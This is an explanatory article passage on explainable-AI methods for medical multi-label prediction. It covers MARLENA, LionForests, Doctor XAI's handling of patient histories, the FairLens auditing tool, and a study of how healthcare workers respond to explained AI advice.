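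A precision of 0.75 on these data means that about a quarter of the cases meeting a typical MARLENA rule are exceptions to it, so this example is not unusual, even though a rival group chose it.

LionForests avoids such errors by using the forest's own trees. A random forest predicts by majority vote, so in a forest of nine trees, five matching votes decide the prediction. LionForests finds the trees that voted for the prediction, keeps just enough of them for a majority, and collects the conditions that the case met in each. Where several trees set limits on the same feature, it keeps the strictest. As long as a case stays within these limits, none of the chosen trees can change its vote, so the forest's prediction cannot change. If too few trees predicted the whole label set, the method uses the conditions from every tree.

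This guarantee makes the rules long and narrow. For the same machine, the LionForests rule uses all six features and requires a torque between 65.2 and 65.5, although torque in the data runs from 4.2 to 76.2. Its rules for whole label sets apply to only 1% to 5% of cases, so a doctor could rarely apply one to the next patient. Mylonas and colleagues reply that expert users tend to prefer longer, more informative rules, but they had not tested their own rules on users either. LionForests also needs access to the model's internals, so it could not explain a hospital's proprietary software or a neural network.

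### Which condition supports which label?

Because MARLENA's tree chooses its questions for all the labels together, the kidney rule cannot explain the prediction of incontinence separately.

Besides joint and separate rules, Mylonas and colleagues offer rules for combinations of labels that often occur together. For the machine above, the separate rules for tool wear and power failure both limit the rotational speed, while the rule for overstrain does not include it. Unlike the single rule for all three failures, the separate rules show the user that speed matters for two of the predictions and, within the limits of the overstrain rule, makes no difference to the third.

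Separate rules take longer to read than a joint rule. On the water quality data, where the average case has about five labels, a joint rule had 16 conditions, while the rules for individual labels had 58 in total and the rules for frequent label combinations had 153.

Other methods can give much shorter explanations. Mylonas and colleagues adapted CHIRPS, another method for random forests, to explain each label separately. On the flags, its rules had about two conditions in total and a precision of 0.94. Both figures are better than MARLENA's, although predicting one label correctly is easier than predicting a whole set. CHIRPS's explanations can also be too short. For the machine's tool wear failure, it produced a rule with no conditions.

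Since 2023, other groups have found more ways to tie explanations to individual labels. One approach looks for sufficient reasons, sets of feature values that are enough to produce a given label, and for changes to the case that would change the decision. Another, which works with any black box, scores each feature for each label and uses the scores to filter if-then rules. For the invented patient, such scores could show that high blood sugar supports the prediction of diabetes and that nothing in particular supports hypothyroidism.

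MARLENA could probably provide something similar if it built a separate tree for each predicted disease. This small change would require no further queries, because the black box has already predicted every label for the 1,000 artificial patients. Panigutti and colleagues did not try it. The doctor would get three rules instead of one, but could see whether the rule for hypothyroidism involved the thyroid.

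## What did it lead to in clinical decision support?

*Doctor XAI* (Panigutti, Perotti and Pedreschi, 2020) adapted MARLENA to patient records made up of a sequence of visits. MARLENA describes each patient with a single row of features, such as age and a blood test result. Hospital records usually have a separate list of diagnoses for each visit, and a recent diagnosis may matter more than an old one.

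Doctor XAI kept MARLENA's main steps, from picking real neighbours to reading a rule off a decision tree. The black box in its experiments was Doctor AI, a neural network that predicts the diagnoses at a patient's next visit from the ICD-9 codes of earlier visits. Doctor XAI chooses neighbours only by their medical histories and ignores their predicted labels. Using those labels had made no noticeable difference in MARLENA.

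### Comparing and altering medical histories

ICD-9 codes form a hierarchy. The digits before the dot give the general condition and those after it add detail. If a method only counted differing codes, a patient with a broken hand would be as far from one with a broken wrist as from one with food poisoning. Doctor XAI instead uses the position of the codes in the hierarchy:

similarity(c₁, c₂) = 2·d(L, R) / (d(c₁, L) + d(c₂, L) + 2·d(L, R))

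Here *L* is the closest category that contains both codes, *R* is the top of the hierarchy, and *d* is the number of steps between two points. If two codes are one step below a shared category, and that category is three steps from the top, their similarity is 6/8, or 0.75. Codes that share only the top have a similarity of 0.

Doctor XAI measures the distance between two visits as the smallest total of edits needed to turn one list of codes into the other. Replacing a code counts as 1 minus its similarity to the new code, and inserting or deleting a code counts as 1. Doctor XAI then aligns the two patients' visits in order, allowing for one history to unfold faster than the other.

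To make an artificial patient, Doctor XAI picks a random code from a real neighbour's history and removes every code with the same prefix. In Panigutti's example, the random code is 276.4, which stands for a disorder of the body's acid-base balance.

| Visit | Real neighbour | Artificial patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 276.1, 276.2 | no codes |
| 2 | 276.4, 530.1 | 530.1 |
| 3 | 507, 530 | 507, 530 |
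| 4 | 276.2, 530.19 | 530.19 |

All the codes that begin with 276 stand for disorders of fluids, salts or acidity. If Doctor XAI removed only 276.4, the black box might make the same prediction because of the related codes still in the record. Grouping codes by prefix also reduces the number of possible alterations. The patient has seven different codes, which allow 2⁷ = 128 combinations of removals, but only three prefixes, which allow 2³ = 8.

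Doctor XAI largely avoids MARLENA's unrealistic combinations because each artificial patient is a real one with some conditions removed. It can still produce odd histories, for example by removing a disease but leaving a complication whose code has a different prefix. Because it only removes codes, it also never tests what the black box would predict if a neighbour had an additional disease.

A decision tree needs one row per patient, so Doctor XAI converts each diagnosis code's history into a number. A diagnosis at the last visit adds 1/2, one at the visit before adds 1/4, and the amount keeps halving for earlier visits. The real neighbour in the table has code 276.2 at the first and last of four visits, which gives 1/16 + 1/2 = 0.5625. Code 276.4 occurs only at the second visit, which gives 1/8 = 0.125.

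The tree's thresholds then relate to when a diagnosis was made. One rule requires the patient's value for code 584.5, a form of acute kidney failure, to be above 0.12. Panigutti and colleagues interpret this as a diagnosis at one or more of the last three visits.

### A test on intensive care patients

They tested Doctor XAI on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. For 1,000 random patients, they explained the ten diagnosis categories, out of 272, that Doctor AI ranked most likely at the next visit. They compared Doctor XAI with two alternatives that sample each code independently, as MARLENA does. The first uses the disease hierarchy to pick neighbours, and the second uses the number of codes they share. The table gives the average fidelity on artificial patients that were not used to train the trees.

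| Real neighbours | Doctor XAI | Hierarchy for neighbours only | No hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 30 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Doctor XAI was clearly ahead with 10 neighbours, but its advantage had almost disappeared with 50. Using the hierarchy only to pick neighbours did not reliably help, so the benefit seems to come from removing related codes together.

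The comparison also has a weakness, because Panigutti and colleagues tested each tree on the same kind of artificial patients it had learned from. Histories that differ only by a few missing groups of codes may be easier for a tree to handle than randomly sampled ones. The researchers did not report fidelity on real patients, which would have been a fairer test.

They also trained trees directly on the real neighbours. With 30 neighbours, these trees had a fidelity of 0.67 and 0.69 in the two alternative set-ups, compared with 0.62 and 0.47 for trees trained on independently sampled patients. Adding artificial patients this way made the explanations less faithful, which supports Panigutti's decision to abandon independent sampling.

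Hit was between 0.98 and 1.00 for all the trees trained on artificial patients. As with MARLENA's results on clinical texts, these high scores are weak evidence, because a tree that predicted no diagnoses would score 262/272, or 0.96.

A more basic problem is that Doctor AI did not predict well. Its ten predictions included 35.0% of the diagnosis categories that patients had at the next visit, while a simple baseline that repeats the ten most frequent categories from the patient's earlier visits included 38.3%. Doctor AI did better than the baseline with 30 predictions, at 63.1% against 49.1%, but Panigutti and colleagues explained the set of ten.

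The MARLENA paper states that good predictions were not its goal, which is reasonable in a test of fidelity. But doctors in a hospital would have been better off with the list of frequent past diagnoses than with these predictions, and that list needs little explanation.

### Auditing a model for errors on patient groups

*FairLens* (Panigutti, Perotti and colleagues, 2021) used Doctor XAI in an audit designed to find groups of patients that a model regularly fails, which an explanation of one prediction cannot show. The audit was meant for someone like a hospital's head of IT, who wants to check a commercial model on the hospital's own records before doctors use it.

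FairLens divides patients by age, gender, ethnicity and type of insurance. For each group, it compares how often the model predicts each diagnosis with how often the diagnosis occurs, and ranks the groups by the overall difference. The auditor picks a group and sees which diagnoses the model predicts too often or too rarely. Because FairLens compares totals, it can miss errors that cancel out, such as when the model fails to predict heart failure in one patient and wrongly predicts it in another.

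Small groups can also score badly by chance. An earlier version of *FairLens* (Panigutti, Perotti and colleagues, 2020) found the largest difference in a group of only 16 young Black men on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. The later version compares each group's score with the scores of 1,000 random samples of the same size.

Once the auditor has chosen a diagnosis, Doctor XAI produces a rule for each patient for whom the model got that diagnosis wrong. FairLens then merges these rules with GLocalX, a method that Monreale helped to develop. GLocalX repeatedly combines similar rules, with the aim of keeping the set small and faithful to the black box. It follows the "local-first" approach that Pedreschi and several colleagues proposed in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018), building a global explanation from explanations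 of single decisions.

For a trial audit, Panigutti and colleagues trained Doctor AI on part of MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database, and treated the model as a commercial product. It predicted heart valve disorders too rarely for Asian patients over 65, one of the groups with the largest differences. Doctor XAI produced 19 rules for the 19 patients whose disorder the model had missed, and GLocalX merged them into five. According to the final report, the model missed 13 of the disorders because the patients had no diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, at their last visit.

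That is medically plausible, since the two conditions often occur together, but "because" is too strong. Artificial patients have no true diagnoses, so a tree trained on them can only learn when the model predicts a valve disorder, not when it is wrong. The rule about atrial fibrillation would apply equally to patients with healthy valves. It also doesn't explain why the model did worse on older Asian patients. Doctor AI receives only diagnosis codes, not age or ethnicity, so the cause must be some difference between this group's medical histories and those of other patients.

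The choice of explainer also matters. *CFIRE* (2025), which presents a newer way of merging local explanations into rules, notes that different explainers generally explain the same prediction differently. The audit might have pointed to different diagnoses if it had used an explainer other than Doctor XAI.

A second audit produced a clearer explanation. It examined a model that assigned ICD-9 codes to discharge notes. Panigutti and colleagues explained the model's predictions with its attention scores, which show how much weight it gives each word, instead of with Doctor XAI. For Medicare patients aged 45 to 65, the model assigned the code for congestive heart failure too often. One of the most important terms was "chf", the usual abbreviation for the disease, which in many of the notes referred to a past episode or to the patient's family history. An auditor can check this explanation by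 reading the notes, and a developer can act on it.

Panigutti and colleagues also tested whether FairLens could find a bias they had created. They removed 90% of the patients in the "other" insurance category from the training data and compared the resulting model with one trained on an unbiased sample of the same size. FairLens moved that category from second to first place among the three types of insurance, while standard measures of accuracy barely changed. This shows that FairLens can detect a severe shortage of training data for one group, but they did not test subtler biases.

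### Healthcare workers and explained advice

Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, tested how people responded to Doctor XAI's explanations. They recruited 31 healthcare workers online and kept the data of 28, including 20 nurses and five doctors.

The participants saw a patient's medical history and estimated the chance that the patient would soon have a heart attack. They then saw the AI's prediction and could revise their estimate. Each did this for two similar patients, once with the prediction alone and once with an explanation as well. The explanation marked in blue the past diagnoses that had influenced the prediction, and in yellow the missing diagnoses that would have changed it.

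The main measure was the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |F − I| / |A − I|

*I* is the first estimate, *F* is the final one and *A* is the AI's advice, which was always 100%. A nurse who went from 50% to 65.5% would have a weight of 15.5/50, or 0.31. The median weight was 0.31 with an explanation and 0 without one, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.002). A median of 0 means that at least half the participants did not change their estimates when they had no explanation.

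The participants' reported trust did not change (p = 0.88), nor did their confidence in their estimates, and their intention to use the system did not differ significantly. *Towards Transparent Healthcare* (Metta, Beretta and colleagues, 2024), an overview by other researchers in Pisa and co-authors of two MARLENA-related projects, nevertheless reports that Doctor XAI's explanations increased trust, which is accurate only if following advice counts as trust.

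More than half of the participants had asked for an explanation when they saw the prediction alone, but most were dissatisfied with the one they got, even though the explanations had influenced them. A doctor complained that the decision had become "a lengthy and arduous process". But a nurse thought such a tool could help nurses argue for keeping a patient in hospital when doctors wanted to discharge them.

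Panigutti worries that explanations may encourage automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Her study could not test this because she and her colleagues chose only patients for whom the AI was right, so moving towards its advice always improved the estimate. The important question for patient safety is whether an explanation helps a doctor notice bad advice or makes it more convincing. Answering it requires a study in which some of the advice is wrong, which Panigutti planned as future work.

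Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues also worked on how the explanations look. In *Co-design of human-centered, explainable AI for clinical decision support*, they argue that researchers have paid much more attention to extracting explanations than to presenting them to users.

### Should hospitals use black boxes at all?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that, for high-stakes decisions, researchers should build models that people can follow directly, such as short lists of rules, instead of explaining black boxes. In her view, these interpretable models need not be less accurate, because developers who study their data carefully can usually find a simple model that does as well. Explaining a black box also forces users to rely on two models, the black box and the surrogate, and the surrogate may be misleading.

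Panigutti herself describes a case that supports Rudin's view. Rich Caruana and colleagues built an interpretable model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. They inspected it and found that it rated patients with asthma as low-risk. This dangerous error arose because those patients had good outcomes but the data did not record their treatment. The error might have gone unnoticed in a black-box model.

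Panigutti accepts the criticism but gives several reasons to keep explaining black boxes. Developers can use explanations to debug their models, and may learn enough from them to build an interpretable one. There is no guarantee that an equally accurate interpretable model exists for every task, or that anyone can find it, and she considers finding one particularly difficult when a model has to predict many labels. A hospital that buys proprietary software cannot inspect its internals, so an auditor needs methods that don't require access to them.

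The argument about debugging is compatible with Rudin's position, because the explanations would be a tool for developers rather than a basis for treating patients. The argument about accuracy is weak for Doctor AI, whose ten predictions were worse than a list of past diagnoses. With 30 predictions it did better than the list, which suggests that it had learned something the list could not provide.

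Auditing is the best reason to explain a black box, because an auditor has to examine the model that doctors will use and cannot replace a vendor's model with a simpler one. But Panigutti goes too far when she calls explanations the only way to audit commercial black boxes. FairLens finds the groups with the largest errors by comparing predictions with records, before it explains anything. A hospital could reject a model on that evidence alone. It could also require access to the model's internals before buying it.

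### Monreale's role and the lab's later projects

Monreale wrote a chapter with Panigutti, Comandé and Pedreschi, "Ethical, societal and legal issues in deep learning for healthcare", for a 2022 book on deep learning in biology and medicine. She is not an author of FairLens or the 2022 user study.

Panigutti's thesis has a chapter on the same subject, with nearly the same title. In it she compares how the United States, China and the European Union approach AI ethics, then discusses the EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI and its rules on medical devices and health data. She draws three aims from this analysis and pursues each in a different part of her research: transparency with MARLENA and Doctor XAI, auditing with FairLens, and human oversight with the user study. Monreale co-wrote the joint chapter, so she contributed to the legal and ethical side of the project as well as the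 technical side, although the chapter does not separate her views from those of her co-authors.

By April 2024, the Pisa researchers had moved on to other methods and kinds of data. Metta and colleagues describe MARLENA in their overview, but not as part of any of their four ongoing projects:

- a tool that explains predictions for patients with acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart
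- explanations for prostate cancer scans, with a hospital in Florence
- a study of diabetes and survival in about 450 liver transplant patients, with a hospital in Pisa
- DoctorXAI++, which would use large language models to generate more realistic artificial patients

MARLENA's rule for the machine failures did not always hold for other cases that met its conditions. The researchers in the heart project address this weakness by taking a rule from LORE and using a theorem prover, software that checks logical proofs, to find out whether the classifier always follows it. The check took an average of 12.6 seconds for rules that held and 68.7 seconds for rules with too few conditions. It requires translating the classifier into the programming language Java, so unlike MARLENA, it does not work on a model whose internals are secret.

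Metta and colleagues present all four as research in progress, not as tools in routine clinical use. The heart project and Doctor XAI had public online demonstrations, where visitors could see explanations that did not affect any patient's treatment.
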